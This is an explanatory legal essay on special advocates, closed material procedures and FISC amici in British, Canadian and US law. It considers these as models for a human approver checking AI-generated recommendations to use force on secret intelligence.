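# Special advocates and closed material procedures as models for a veto over secret evidence in automated uses of force

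## Why is a lawyer allowed to see evidence that the person affected cannot?

Special advocates are security-cleared lawyers in British courts who see evidence that the government withholds from the person affected. They argue for that person's interests in hearings the person cannot attend, but they are not that person's lawyers and take no instructions. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration appeals and later extended it to detention, financial restrictions and ordinary civil claims. Canada has its own version. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance for intelligence purposes and usually hears only from the government, can call on a cleared outside expert known as an amicus curiae.

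The same problem can arise outside a courtroom. An AI system may propose a person or object for a strike, raid or arrest (a force recommendation), and the official who must consent under the rules (the approver) may not be allowed to read the intelligence behind it. Whether a cleared tester could help the approver depends on what such testers do in court and why courts came to need them.

### The rule and the case for an exception

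Natural justice is the common law's term for the minimum standards of fair procedure. One of its rules is that a judge must ignore anything one party puts forward unless every other party has had the chance to see it and respond. Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, restates the rule and calls closed material procedures a derogation from it. These court rules allow a decision to rest partly on closed material, which is evidence that the court may use but one party (the excluded party) may not see, because disclosure would harm national security or another public interest. Open material is evidence that all parties may see.

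Letting people see the evidence against them protects the accuracy of the judgment as well as the person in court. In *Human Rights Law and the 'War on Terror'*, a lecture given while he was a Supreme Court justice, Kerr (2013) quotes a 1962 ruling that a right to be heard is worth something only if the accused knows the evidence and can correct or contradict it. Kerr himself argues that a judge who reads everything may be no better placed than one who reads only part, because evidence that nobody can challenge "may positively mislead", and the party that supplies it largely controls what the judge sees and in what form. If an intelligence report places a suspect at a meeting, for example, perhaps only the suspect can say that he was in hospital that day, or that the likely informant owes him money.

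The state's reasons for secrecy are serious too. A suspect who learns what an informant reported may work out who the informant is, and the informant may be killed. A method of interception stops working once its targets know about it. Much intelligence comes from allies, who share it on condition that it is not passed on. Canada is a net importer of security information, and its Supreme Court has accepted that disclosure would damage the supply.

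Secret material can also help the excluded party's case. The claimant in *Al-Libi*, whom the United States holds at Guantanamo Bay, alleges that British intelligence officers sent questions for interrogators to ask him in secret CIA prisons. If records exist that would prove this, the agencies he accuses hold them.

### Four ways to handle a secret

The state can disclose the evidence and accept the damage. If it refuses and cannot win without the evidence, it may have to pay to settle the case. Six former detainees, some of whom had been held at Guantanamo, sued the British government for complicity in their mistreatment. Ministers settled the claims in 2010, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Tomkins (2014), in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*, puts the total at £20 million plus legal expenses.

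Public interest immunity is an older solution. The court leaves the sensitive evidence out of the case, so neither the parties nor the judge can rely on it. Tomkins traces the modern law to a wartime case about a submarine that sank during tests, killing 99 servicemen. The families sued the manufacturers, the Admiralty certified that the plans had to stay secret, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, held in 1942 that judges could not question a minister's certificate. The claim went ahead without the plans and failed, and nobody can say whether the plans would have changed the result.

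English judges have made the final decision on such certificates since 1968. The government must now show that the evidence is relevant and that disclosure would carry a real risk of serious harm to an important public interest. It must then weigh that harm against the harm secrecy would do to justice. The judge repeats this weighing and considers whether more limited disclosure, such as a redacted document, would be enough. This process keeps the parties equal but can remove evidence that is central to the dispute. A claimant may lose the only proof of what happened, or the government may lose its defence.

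A third possibility is to let only the judge read the material. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints of unlawful surveillance, may hear each side separately and generally cannot tell the complainant that an oral hearing took place. The European Court of Human Rights accepted those rules in 2010. It later accepted a Czech procedure in which judges assessed the secret evidence on the applicant's behalf. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the court, described those judges as also acting as defence lawyers.

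Canada's Supreme Court took a stricter view in 2007, when it struck down a scheme for deporting non-citizens on secret evidence that only one judge examined. A judge can notice that two documents contradict each other, or insist on some evidence for each important point. But the judge sees only what ministers supply and knows nothing else about the person, so even a conscientious judge has little chance of noticing what is missing.

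The remaining option is to add a security-cleared third party who has a reason to challenge the evidence and can read it alongside the judge. This keeps the material secret while allowing the court to rely on it. According to Chamberlain, a special advocate typically both tests the case for keeping material closed and argues about what the material proves.

Most of the disadvantage falls on the excluded party, who can now lose because of evidence that public interest immunity would have removed, and who might never learn why he lost. Tomkins adds that in immigration and similar procedures nobody weighs the harm to justice. Once material counts as sensitive, it stays closed unless the special advocate can persuade the court otherwise. In *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011), the case that the former detainees had brought, the UK Supreme Court held that judges could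 not substitute a closed material procedure for public interest immunity without Parliament's authority. The court thought special advocates could mitigate some of the procedure's defects but not cure them, because in many cases they would have no instructions on the closed evidence.

### Chahal and the Canadian example

Britain adopted the security-cleared lawyer because it lost a case brought by Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist. He had been in prison since August 1990 while the Home Secretary tried to deport him to India as a threat to national security. He had no right of appeal. He could put his side to an advisory panel, chaired by an appeal court judge, which read the secret evidence, but he could not bring a lawyer and received only an outline of the grounds. The panel's advice was confidential and did not bind the Home Secretary. The ordinary courts never saw the full material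 and could check only that the Home Secretary had weighed the risk to Chahal against the risk to the country.

The Strasbourg court decided *Chahal v United Kingdom* in November 1996. A majority of thirteen to six thought the panel a sufficient safeguard against arbitrary detention. But all the judges agreed that the panel was not a court, and that Chahal had no effective remedy for his complaint that he would face ill-treatment in India. They cited Canada as evidence that a state could protect its sources and still give the individual a substantial measure of fair procedure. Amnesty International, Liberty and other groups had told them that in Canada a Federal Court judge heard such cases with the help of a security-cleared lawyer, who cross-examined the witnesses while the person concerned was out of the room.

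Parliament responded with the Special Immigration Appeals Commission Act 1997. It replaced the advisory panel with a tribunal that could decide appeals, and provided for special advocates to appear before it.

The Strasbourg judges had misunderstood Canada's procedures. Jenkins (2011), in *There and Back Again*, calls their description seriously flawed and blames poor comparative method. The judges appear to have treated two procedures as one. The security-cleared lawyers worked for the Security Intelligence Review Committee, a watchdog over Canada's intelligence service, but from 1988 the government could bypass the committee and take cases against foreign nationals to a Federal Court judge.

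The committee's procedure was also more generous than Britain's. Susan Pollak, the committee's executive director, told senators that it could summon witnesses and compel documents (Senate of Canada, *Proceedings of the Special Senate Committee on Anti-terrorism*, 2008). Its lawyers could still speak to a complainant after reading the secret file, and could put the complainant's questions to government witnesses in the closed hearing. Pollak said that no lawyer had ever inadvertently disclosed classified information in those conversations, though this was the committee's account of its own record. British special advocates cannot compel documents, and once they have seen the closed material, they may communicate with the excluded party only under tight restrictions.

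After the 2007 ruling, Canada's Parliament could have returned to the committee's procedure, which the Supreme Court had described with approval. Instead it adopted the weaker British model of special advocates, in a law that came into force in February 2008. Jenkins finds it ironic that Canada copied a British system that was itself based on a mistake about Canada.

In Britain the procedure spread beyond immigration. In 2001 Parliament let ministers detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely, and the Special Immigration Appeals Commission heard their challenges. Some detainees refused to take part because the law officers who appointed the special advocates also advised the ministers responsible for the detention. Lord Scott, one of the judges who declared the detention unlawful in 2004, wrote that indefinite imprisonment on an undisclosed denunciation was "the stuff of nightmares".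 Kerr quotes this passage but credits it to Lord Hope. In 2005 control orders replaced detention. They restricted suspects outside prison, sometimes almost to the point of house arrest, and could also rest on closed material.

A 2008 Act then allowed closed hearings when the Treasury cut a business off from the financial sector, as it did to the Iranian Bank Mellat, and special advocates later appeared in asset-freezing cases. Even the Parole Board used a special advocate, although the statute did not provide for one. *Balancing Rights of Prisoner and Society*, a note on the resulting case, quotes Lord Steyn, who dissented and called the result a "phantom hearing".

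Regulations made in 2004 allowed employment tribunals to hear secret evidence, according to the UKSC Blog's *Case Preview*. One claimant, Tariq, had lost his job at the UK Border Agency. The agency told him that he was closely related to a suspected terrorist and that relatives might put pressure on him, though it did not suspect Tariq himself. He brought a discrimination claim. In 2011 the Supreme Court held by eight to one that, because his liberty was not at stake, he had no right even to a gist, a summary of the closed material that the government could safely give him. Kerr, the only dissenter, saw no principled reason for the essentials of a fair trial to vary with the kind of claim.

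According to Tomkins, a parliamentary committee had by 2010 counted 21 contexts in which the law allowed special advocates, and 14 in which courts and tribunals had used them. The Justice and Security Act 2013 then made closed material procedures available in civil litigation generally.

### Seeing, arguing and stopping

Cleared third parties differ mainly in whom they serve. A special advocate represents the interests of the excluded party without answering to that party. Counsel to a tribunal works for the tribunal. Pollak insisted in evidence to the Senate of Canada that the review committee's lawyers cross-examined government witnesses because the committee wanted to know whether the evidence was reliable, not as advocates for the complainant. An amicus in the US surveillance court likewise has no client and is not a party. The United States also has special attorneys, a role Congress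 created in 1996 for a court that would deport suspected foreign terrorists. A special attorney examines classified evidence on behalf of a permanent resident and may challenge its truth in private.

Someone allowed to see evidence that is withheld from the person affected could also be allowed to argue against it and to stop the action that depends on it. The panel in Chahal's case could see everything, but nobody who had read the secret evidence argued against it on his behalf, and the Home Secretary could ignore the panel's conclusion. A special advocate can see the evidence and argue against it, but the power to stop a deportation or lift a restriction belongs to the court or tribunal, which the advocate has to persuade.

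The Canadian committee once had a power between advice and a veto, which is the power to stop an action. For a time, ministers could not certify a non-citizen as a security threat until the committee had investigated. This requirement could delay a certification, but the government still made the final decision.

Someone who must approve a use of force may be able to veto it but not see the evidence for it. That approver is more like the English judges in Chahal's case than like Chahal. The judges could in principle quash the minister's decision, but could not examine the intelligence behind it. An approver who consents without seeing the evidence is trusting whoever selected the intelligence and whoever built the system that processed it. A security-cleared tester might read the closed inputs and argue against the recommendation, and the approver would then decide whether to refuse.

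Neither the approver nor the target will have seen the evidence, and the target will probably not know that anyone is considering force. Someone would therefore have to decide whom the tester works for. A tester who works for the approver, as counsel works for a tribunal, may report that the recommendation is sound, but a special advocate for the target would still have to look for the best case against it.

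## How does a British closed material procedure work?

### From *Al Rawi* to the 2013 Act

British courts have been able to use a closed material procedure in ordinary civil claims only since 2013. The government had first asked the courts to create one in *Al Rawi*, the damages claim by former detainees. Its open defence admitted that the claimants had been transferred and detained, but disputed the alleged mistreatment and denied liability. The government also wanted to file a closed defence and rely on closed evidence, with special advocates representing the claimants' interests and the judge giving part of the judgment in secret. It argued partly from the volume of material, since it thought it might hold 250,000 relevant documents and lawyers might have to consider public interest immunity for 140,000 of them. That would probably take 60 lawyers three years or more.

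A High Court judge agreed that courts had the power to order a closed procedure, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. The UK Supreme Court heard the government's appeal even though the claims had by then settled. Lord Dyson, who gave the leading judgment, did not think a closed procedure would save any work. He also thought it would favour whoever held the secrets. The government would know whether its documents helped its case, and so whether to ask for a closed hearing, while a claimant who had never seen them could only guess. Lord Kerr worried that a closed procedure would encourage the government to claim too much secrecy. Under public interest immunity, the government cannot use what it keeps secret, so it has a reason to limit its claims. If the judge will read the material anyway, the government gives up very little by claiming that all of it is sensitive.

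The judges all agreed that only Parliament could replace public interest immunity with a closed procedure, but they disagreed about whether a court could add one after the immunity process was over. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lord Dyson, Lord Kerr and two others held that it could not. Lord Mance and Lady Hale would have allowed it where the claimant consented, because the court would otherwise have to throw the claim out. The Court of Appeal had done that in 2001 to a police informer who sued for payment, holding that nobody could try his claim fairly without exposing police secrets. Lord Brown, who voted with Lord Dyson, thought that nothing resembling a normal court could try claims like *Al Rawi*.

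Brown also doubted that Parliament would act quickly, but the new law was in force within two years. In *Legislative Scrutiny*, its second report on the bill, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recalled that the government's evidence had not persuaded it that a significant and growing number of civil cases needed the procedure.

The Justice and Security Act 2013 applies to civil cases in the High Court, the Court of Appeal, the Supreme Court and Scotland's Court of Session. It does not apply to criminal trials. Material is "sensitive" under the Act only if disclosing it would damage national security. The government had proposed a broader test in *Al Rawi*, under which harm to international relations or to the detection of crime would also have been enough. Part 82 of the Civil Procedure Rules sets out the detailed steps for England and Wales.

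### Asking for a closed procedure

A court can allow closed material in a case by making a declaration under section 6 of the 2013 Act. Any party can apply for a declaration, and so can a government minister who is not a party. The court can also make one without an application, as it did in a challenge to rulings by the chair of a public inquiry, reported in Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan*. The judge held that the Act had to govern the national security material, but that a common law power could protect other secrets in the same case.

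The applicant gives the other parties at least 14 days' notice, then files its reasons and the secret material supporting the application, which can be a sample of what the case will eventually involve. The court must find that two conditions are met. First, a party would have to disclose sensitive material in the case, or would have to but for an obstacle such as a possible claim to public interest immunity, the statutory ban on using intercepted communications, or the party's own choice not to rely on the material. Second, a declaration would serve "the fair and effective administration of justice".

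Ministers must consider public interest immunity before they apply for a declaration, and must explain to the court why they did not claim it. But WLR Daily's *CF v Security Service and others; Mohamed v Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2013) reports an early ruling that a court may make a declaration before anyone has claimed immunity or a judge has decided the claim. In *Al Rawi*, even the judges who would have allowed some closed hearings had wanted the immunity process finished first.

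The explanatory notes to the Justice and Security Act 2013 describe the declaration as an "in principle" decision, which does not settle whether the government may withhold any particular document. Judges have sometimes struggled to make even that decision without knowing what the government's secret case would be. The rules now let a judge order a draft closed summary of that case, or a draft closed defence. The special advocate may also read the draft, but nobody can use it for any other purpose.

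The claimant can attend more of this hearing than the original rules suggested. Those rules required the court to hear the whole application without the claimant or the claimant's lawyers. In a 2014 case, *Sarkandi*, a judge read them as excluding the claimant's side only during discussion of the closed material. Ministers accepted that reading in *Closed Material Procedure* (2024), the Ministry of Justice's response to a review by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley. *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* removed the old wording and also stopped courts from managing costs through budgets once they have made a declaration. Ministers had feared that a published budget would reveal how much closed material there was.

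### The advocate and the closed file

The Attorney General must be told as soon as a minister decides to apply. Under section 9, the Attorney General may appoint a special advocate for the party who will be excluded; separate law officers do this in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The appointment is discretionary, but the government cannot rely on sensitive material against that party at a hearing until an advocate has been appointed. In practice, the excluded party almost always chooses the advocate, as the High Court noted in *Al-Libi*. Restrictions on contact between the party and the advocate begin when the government serves closed material on the advocate.

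The government then has to send the court and the special advocate the material it wants to withhold, with a statement of its reasons. A party must normally disclose documents that damage its own case or help its opponent, as well as those it relies on. That duty still applies after a declaration, but the declaration changes who receives the documents.

The parties can argue about where the government should search for documents before they argue about what should stay secret. In *Al-Libi* the High Court made a declaration by consent in June 2024, six days after the government applied. A year later the government set out its plan for searching its files. The claimant objected that the searches were too narrow, and his special advocates agreed. They argued that the government should start from the searches it had already made for similar claims about secret CIA prisons. They won on the scope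 of disclosure in December 2025, eighteen months after the declaration, but the government still had to produce a timetable. The special advocates' work was useful because the claimant's own lawyers had not seen what the earlier searches produced, and so could not have argued the point fully.

Once the material arrives, the special advocate reads it and considers which parts need to be secret. If she accepts that all of it does, she tells the court, normally within 14 days. Otherwise the two sides list their disagreements with brief reasons, and the judge hears them both in the claimant's absence. She might point out that a supposedly secret fact is already in a newspaper, or that a paragraph could be released with one name removed.

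### Disclosing the evidence or losing the use of it

Under section 8, if disclosure would damage national security, the judge must let the government withhold the material, however badly the claimant needs it. The judge considers the interests of justice earlier, when deciding whether to allow a closed procedure at all, and may have seen only part of the evidence by then.

A judge who allows the government to withhold material must consider ordering the government to give the claimant a gist, or summary, that contains nothing damaging. Section 14 preserves the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which in some cases requires the government to reveal more.

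The judge may also decide that disclosing a document would do no damage, and refuse permission to withhold it. The government can still withhold the document, as it can a gist that the judge has ordered, but it must then accept the consequences in the case, which depend on what the material contains.

If the material might weaken the government's case or help the claimant's, the judge may stop the government relying on the relevant points, or direct it to make a concession or take some other step. In any other case, the judge may bar it from relying on the material. The distinction prevents the government from gaining by withholding evidence that hurts its case. If a file contains an officer's warning that an informant tells lies, for example, leaving the warning out of the trial would help the government, so the judge can make the government concede that the informant was unreliable.

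The government faced a similar choice under public interest immunity. If a judge ordered disclosure, it had to comply or give up part of its case. Section 8 keeps that choice in a procedure that otherwise lets the government use secret evidence. This is the closest British civil procedure comes to a veto over untested evidence, because if the government refuses to provide a gist that the judge thinks safe, it can no longer count on winning with the underlying evidence.

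However, only the judge can exercise this power, not the special advocate, and only after refusing permission to withhold material or ordering a gist. If the judge agrees that an intelligence report is too sensitive to disclose or summarise, the report can still be used at trial and, subject to Article 6, can decide the result.

Section 8's sanctions also affect only what the government may argue in the proceedings. MI5, the domestic security service, might be unable to use an informant's report in a damages claim but could still rely on it to put someone under surveillance, or send it to an ally. To stop the government from acting, a court would have to make some other order, such as one quashing a minister's decision. Many civil claims, including those in *Al Rawi*, are brought long after the harm.

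If an approver of force disregards an input that an agency will not let anyone test, and the remaining evidence is too weak, the approver can refuse the strike or raid itself, which a trial judge cannot do. The rule about evidence in section 8 might therefore carry over, but the power to stop the action would have to come from the rule requiring the approver's consent.

### Review, trial and judgment

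Under section 7, the judge must keep the declaration under review and may revoke it at any time. The judge must also review it formally once the parties have finished disclosing documents before trial, taking account of everything the court has received, including material produced after the declaration. If the closed procedure no longer serves the fair and effective administration of justice, the judge must revoke the declaration. The parties would then go back to public interest immunity, which the Act leaves in place.

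In practice this safeguard depends heavily on whether the judge has doubts. A judge who thinks the declaration should stand can confirm it without a hearing, but one who is unsure must invite written submissions from the parties and the special advocate, who have 28 days to respond. Any party can apply for revocation, although the excluded party must do so without knowing what the secret evidence is.

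Before trial, the special advocate can also set out a written case on the secret evidence in a "special advocate's position statement". She can add facts or grounds that arise from the closed material, including alternatives to the claimant's case, as long as she does not contradict that case. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee discussed a draft of the rule allowing this in October 2025, as a way of codifying what special advocates already did.

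The trial has open and closed hearings. The claimant's lawyers call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses in the open hearings, and the special advocate does this in the closed ones. The judge may accept evidence that ordinary rules would exclude. Under Part 82, the court must prevent disclosures that would damage national security and, subject to that duty, must satisfy itself that it has the material to decide the case properly.

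If the reasons for a decision include secrets, the judge writes an open judgment for everyone and a closed one for the government and the special advocate. The government receives notice before the claimant sees the open judgment and has five days to ask for changes on national security grounds. The special advocate sees any request and can oppose it.

Many claims settle before they reach this point, and special advocates have little part in settlement talks. Ouseley wanted them to be allowed to attend mediation. Ministers refused because they thought the talks were generally about open matters and that it was risky to bring someone who knew the secrets into an unsecured room. The claimant's own lawyers, as Brown had pointed out in *Al Rawi*, have difficulty advising on an offer because they don't know how strong the case against their client is, while the government's lawyers know both the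 open and the closed parts of the case.

### When an appeal court should close its doors

Appeal judges may be asked to read a closed judgment before they can tell whether it matters. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No. 1)* (2013), decided six days before section 6 came into force. The bank was challenging a 2009 Treasury order against it, and the closed hearings took place under the 2008 Act. The trial judge had upheld the order in an open judgment and a much shorter closed one.

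The Treasury's lawyer told the Supreme Court that looking at the closed judgment could change the result. The bank's lawyers disagreed, and so did the special advocates, who had read the judgment. The court decided by six to three that it had the power to hold a closed hearing, and by five to four that it should. The hearing lasted about 20 minutes. Lord Neuberger, who gave the majority judgment, admitted afterwards that it had been pointless, because nothing in the closed judgment could have affected the outcome.

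The majority had suspected this before they read the closed judgment. But they thought they might overturn the decisions of judges who had read it, and did not want to risk injustice to the Treasury by refusing to read it themselves. The four dissenters on this point thought the Treasury should have had to show convincingly that a closed hearing was necessary. The court of nine found the government's assertion hard to refuse even though people who had read the document, and had no interest in exaggerating its importance, said it was not needed.

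Neuberger's guidance for later appeals is partly in line with the dissenters' view. He expected very few appeals to need closed material, and told appeal courts to be robust when someone asks for it. A lawyer who wants a closed hearing must consider whether it is strictly necessary, and should be able to give convincing reasons in open court. If the judges have to look at a secret document, they should ask whether counsel can discuss it indirectly in open court without revealing its contents. If a closed hearing is unavoidable, the excluded party should receive as much information as possible beforehand, and the special advocates should know which passages the other side will use and why.

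He also asked trial judges to identify in their open judgments each conclusion that depends even partly on closed material, and to say as much as they safely can about that material. A losing party then at least knows which findings rest on evidence it could not see.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a British engineer called Leila Haddad spends five weeks in a foreign prison. She sues the Home Office in the High Court, alleging that MI5 caused her arrest by passing on information it should have known was false. MI5 holds a report from an informant who said that Haddad met an arms buyer in Vienna on 3 March. In its open defence, the Home Office neither confirms nor denies that MI5 shared any information about her.

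The Home Office applies for a declaration and gives the judge the informant's report. Haddad learns of the application, but not what the report contains. She nominates a special advocate and tells the advocate about her own work, her travels and people who might hold a grudge against her. Haddad does not mention teaching a course in Leeds on 3 March, because she has no reason to think the date matters. The special advocate then receives the report and can no longer discuss the case freely with Haddad. At the hearing, Haddad's own lawyers argue that public interest immunity would be enough. The judge decides that nobody could fairly judge MI5's conduct without knowing what it had read, and makes the declaration.

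MI5 searches its files and finds a note, written two days before it sent the allegation abroad, in which one of its officers doubted the informant. The note helps Haddad, so the Home Office must disclose it to the special advocate. The advocate accepts that the informant's name and exact words must stay secret, but argues that the date and city can be released because the supposed meeting took place during a conference with hundreds of guests. The judge agrees and orders a one-sentence gist: MI5 had a report that Haddad met an arms buyer in Vienna on 3 March.

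The Home Office serves the gist, and Haddad's lawyers file the attendance sheets from Leeds. The judge reviews the declaration and keeps it in force because MI5's reasons for trusting the informant are still secret. At the closed hearing, the special advocate shows the attendance sheets to an MI5 witness and asks why the agency passed on the allegation after its own officer had questioned it. The judge finds that the meeting never happened and that MI5 should have known the report was unreliable. Haddad wins damages. The judge gives both findings in an open judgment, stating that the second rests partly on closed evidence, and discusses the informant in a closed judgment.

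| Stage | Haddad and her lawyers | Special advocate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Notice and any open reasons | The informant's report and the secret reasons | The same secret papers |
| Disclosure | The one-sentence gist | The report and the officer's note | The report, the note and both sides' arguments about secrecy |
| Trial | The open hearing | The open evidence and the closed hearing | Both hearings |
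| Judgment | The open judgment | Both judgments | Writes both |

The Home Office sees everything in the table, as well as any files that its searches found and it wrongly treated as irrelevant.

If the Home Office had refused to serve the gist, perhaps because the informant was still in danger, the judge could not have forced it to. But the officer's note supports Haddad's case, so the judge could have directed the Home Office to concede that it had no reliable evidence of any meeting, and Haddad might then have won without hearing about Vienna.

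The result could be very different if only three people had known about the supposed meeting. The date and city might then identify the informant, and the judge would have to let the Home Office withhold them. Unless Article 6 required more, the report would go to trial without the gist. The special advocate could still use the officer's note, but she would know nothing about the course in Leeds, and the judge might well believe the informant.

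Even if Haddad wins, the court orders the Home Office to pay her money. The report stays in MI5's files, and nothing in section 8 prevents an officer from relying on it the next time she flies.

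## How do the American versions work?

Leila Haddad, the engineer in the example, knew she was in a lawsuit, but a person whose emails the FBI wants to read for intelligence purposes is not told about the application, because a warning would defeat the surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) therefore hears most applications ex parte, with only the government present. It can appoint an amicus to argue against the government's reading of the law, but amici appear in only a few matters a year.

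Another American court, the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, can deport people on classified evidence. Its statute provides for something closer to a special advocate. Under the statute, the case can also end if the government cannot tell the person enough to prepare a defence.

### Hearing one side

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after revelations that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (Goitein, 2026) described the system to a Senate committee on behalf of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. To wiretap someone inside the United States, the government must show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. An American citizen or permanent resident counts as an "agent" only if potentially involved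 in crimes such as espionage, sabotage or terrorism.

The government normally sends the court a draft about a week before it files the application. The court's lawyers read the draft and ask questions, and the judge may tell the government that the application is likely to fail. The government can then add facts, ask for less or drop the application. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that about a quarter of the matters submitted over three months had changed in substance during review.

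The court administration's annual reports suggest a similar rate in later years. In 2018 the court dealt with 1,318 applications. It granted 985 without changes, modified 261, refused 42 in part and refused 30 outright. In 2016 it refused only 9 of 1,752 outright. The judges do more than sign what they receive, but the figures don't show how many of the unchanged applications contained mistakes. The court's lawyers work from the government's account of its evidence, and the FBI's flawed applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, passed this review four times.

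For surveillance of foreigners abroad, the court does not review individual targets. Section 702 of the Act, added in 2008, lets the government collect a foreigner's communications from American companies, including messages to and from Americans. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the broad kinds of intelligence they want, such as information about terrorism or weapons proliferation. The court approves the certifications and the procedures for handling the data, and the agencies choose the targets. Goitein puts the number of targets at 89,138 in 2013 and 291,824 in 2024.

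Proposals for a court to review drone strikes have often used the FISC as their model, so the difference between approving a person and approving a procedure is important. An official who has approved the rules an AI system uses to select targets has not checked whether any particular target meets them.

### What an amicus may do

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 created the present role of amicus at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Two years earlier Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed that the court was secretly approving the bulk collection of Americans' phone records without hearing from anyone who opposed the programme.

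The presiding judges of the FISC and of the court that reviews its decisions jointly designate at least five people to serve as amici, all of whom must be eligible for security clearance. They can be experts in privacy and civil liberties, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field. A judge who thinks an application presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law must either appoint an amicus or issue a finding that the appointment would not be appropriate. In all other cases the judge may appoint one.

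This trigger leaves out the most ordinary kind of mistake, which is getting the facts wrong. Suppose the FBI wants to wiretap a man because it has confused him with his cousin. The law is familiar, so the judge doesn't have to appoint an adviser. An AI system that recommends force is also more likely to misidentify someone than to raise a new legal question, so an adviser appointed on the FISC's terms might never see the file.

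Once appointed, the amicus can read the application, earlier rulings and any other material that the court considers relevant to the task. The amicus can see classified documents only if that is consistent with national security, and the government need not hand over privileged material. The statute lists legal arguments for privacy and civil liberties among the amicus's duties, but the court may want technical advice instead. Unlike a British special advocate, an amicus defends the target's privacy only if the court has asked for that argument.

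The amicus has no contact with the target and takes no instructions. If the judge rejects the amicus's argument, the surveillance can begin at once. The FISC may refer a question of law to the review court, but the amicus has no right of appeal and cannot require a referral.

### Two disputes about FBI searches

Amici have had some influence on how the FBI searches the messages it obtains under Section 702. The government collects these messages by targeting foreigners, but FBI staff can search them for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

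In 2015 the court appointed Amy Jeffress, a former Justice Department lawyer, as an amicus to advise on these searches. She argued that the FBI should not be free to look through foreign intelligence for evidence of ordinary crimes. Judge Thomas Hogan disagreed and approved the procedures, but he ordered the government to report to the court each time FBI staff ran a search for evidence of an ordinary crime and then read information about an American.

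Amici were more successful in 2018. A new law required the FBI to record each search term it used to find information about an American. The FBI proposed to record all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans, and Judge James Boasberg held that this broke the law. He also described searches that had no proper justification, including one that used more than 70,000 identifiers belonging to people with access to FBI buildings and systems.

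The amici suggested requiring staff to explain in writing, before reading any messages a search found, why they had expected the search to produce foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Boasberg agreed that the existing procedures were inadequate without a safeguard of this kind. The government appealed and lost on the record-keeping point in 2019. It then adopted both the record-keeping change and the requirement for written explanations.

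That was a victory, but the rule only worked where the FBI followed it. Goitein told the Senate that FBI staff using one search method later failed to record the factual basis for searches about Americans or to get a lawyer's approval. Nobody tracked or audited those searches, so nobody knows how many there were or how many broke the rules. According to Goitein, recent court opinions and a report by the Justice Department's inspector general suggest the FBI's known violations have become less frequent, though the inspector general thought it was too soon to say the problem was over.

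The 2018 amici persuaded the court to require a written reason while there was still time for someone to question it. An approver of force could likewise require the analyst to explain in writing why they believe a recommendation before anyone acts on it. This requirement would not help if another part of the system could send recommendations without a written explanation.

### The 2024 changes

Congress changed the amicus's role in April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. Amici must now keep to the specific issues the court identifies. Where practicable, the court should also choose people who know about intelligence collection as well as privacy and civil liberties. Goitein objects that the Act limits what amici can say and tilts selection towards former government personnel.

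Both changes have some justification. Surveillance applications can be urgent, and an amicus who raises every possible objection may delay a decision without improving it. An amicus who has never worked with intelligence may also misunderstand how an agency collects it, or not know what to ask. The Act also gave amici a more regular role in the annual Section 702 review, where the court must now appoint one unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay.

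But the limit on issues takes away much of the reason for having an amicus. A judge who already knows which points are doubtful can question the government about them. An amicus, who comes to the file fresh, is most useful for finding points the judge has missed, but may no longer be free to raise them. The expertise rule is easier to defend, though most people who know from experience how intelligence agencies work have worked for one.

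Some members of Congress have tried instead to expand the role of amici. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment by Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy that would have made the court presume it needed an amicus in more kinds of cases, including investigations of political candidates, religious groups and journalists. It would also have let amici see more of the underlying evidence and ask the court to refer a question to the review court. The bill containing the amendment never became law. In January 2026 Goitein was still asking Congress to strengthen the amici's role.

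Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the amicus provision did not, because it is in a permanent part of the Act. Surveillance under Section 702 can continue despite the lapse, because the court had already approved a certification that runs until March 2027 and remains in force. For the same reason, anyone who wants to end a standing permission to use force would also have to cancel the approvals already given under it.

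### A court that can end the case

The government can use what it learns from this kind of surveillance to deport someone. The Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the removal court may admit such evidence even if the person it concerns cannot review it.

Congress set up the Alien Terrorist Removal Court in 1996. Lawmakers believed that foreign terrorists were using ordinary deportation procedures to delay their removal. They also wanted a way to rely on classified information, especially from other countries, without exposing it. The government brought no cases for thirty years. Vladeck (2026), in *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court's First Case*, thinks doubts about whether the procedure is constitutional were almost certainly a large part of the reason.

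The court has five federal district judges, all of whom currently also sit on the FISC. The Attorney General first applies in secret. A judge reads the application without hearing from the other side and decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the person is an "alien terrorist", and that ordinary deportation proceedings would put national security at risk. If so, the court holds a public hearing, where the person can have a lawyer, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The government only has to prove that its case is more likely than not to be true. Human Rights Watch's *US Activates Long Unused Deportation Court* (2026) adds that the person cannot challenge evidence as unlawfully obtained by the government.

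If the government wants to use classified evidence, the judge examines it in private and the government drafts an unclassified summary. The judge must decide whether the summary is "sufficient to enable the alien to prepare a defense". If it is not, the government may revise it once. If the revised version is also insufficient, the hearing normally ends, although the government can appeal.

Suppose the secret evidence is an informant's report that a man handed over money in a Houston car park on 4 May. A summary saying that he "supported terrorism" would give him nothing to answer, and the judge could reject it. The government would then have to add something useful, such as the date, or stop trying to deport him through this court.

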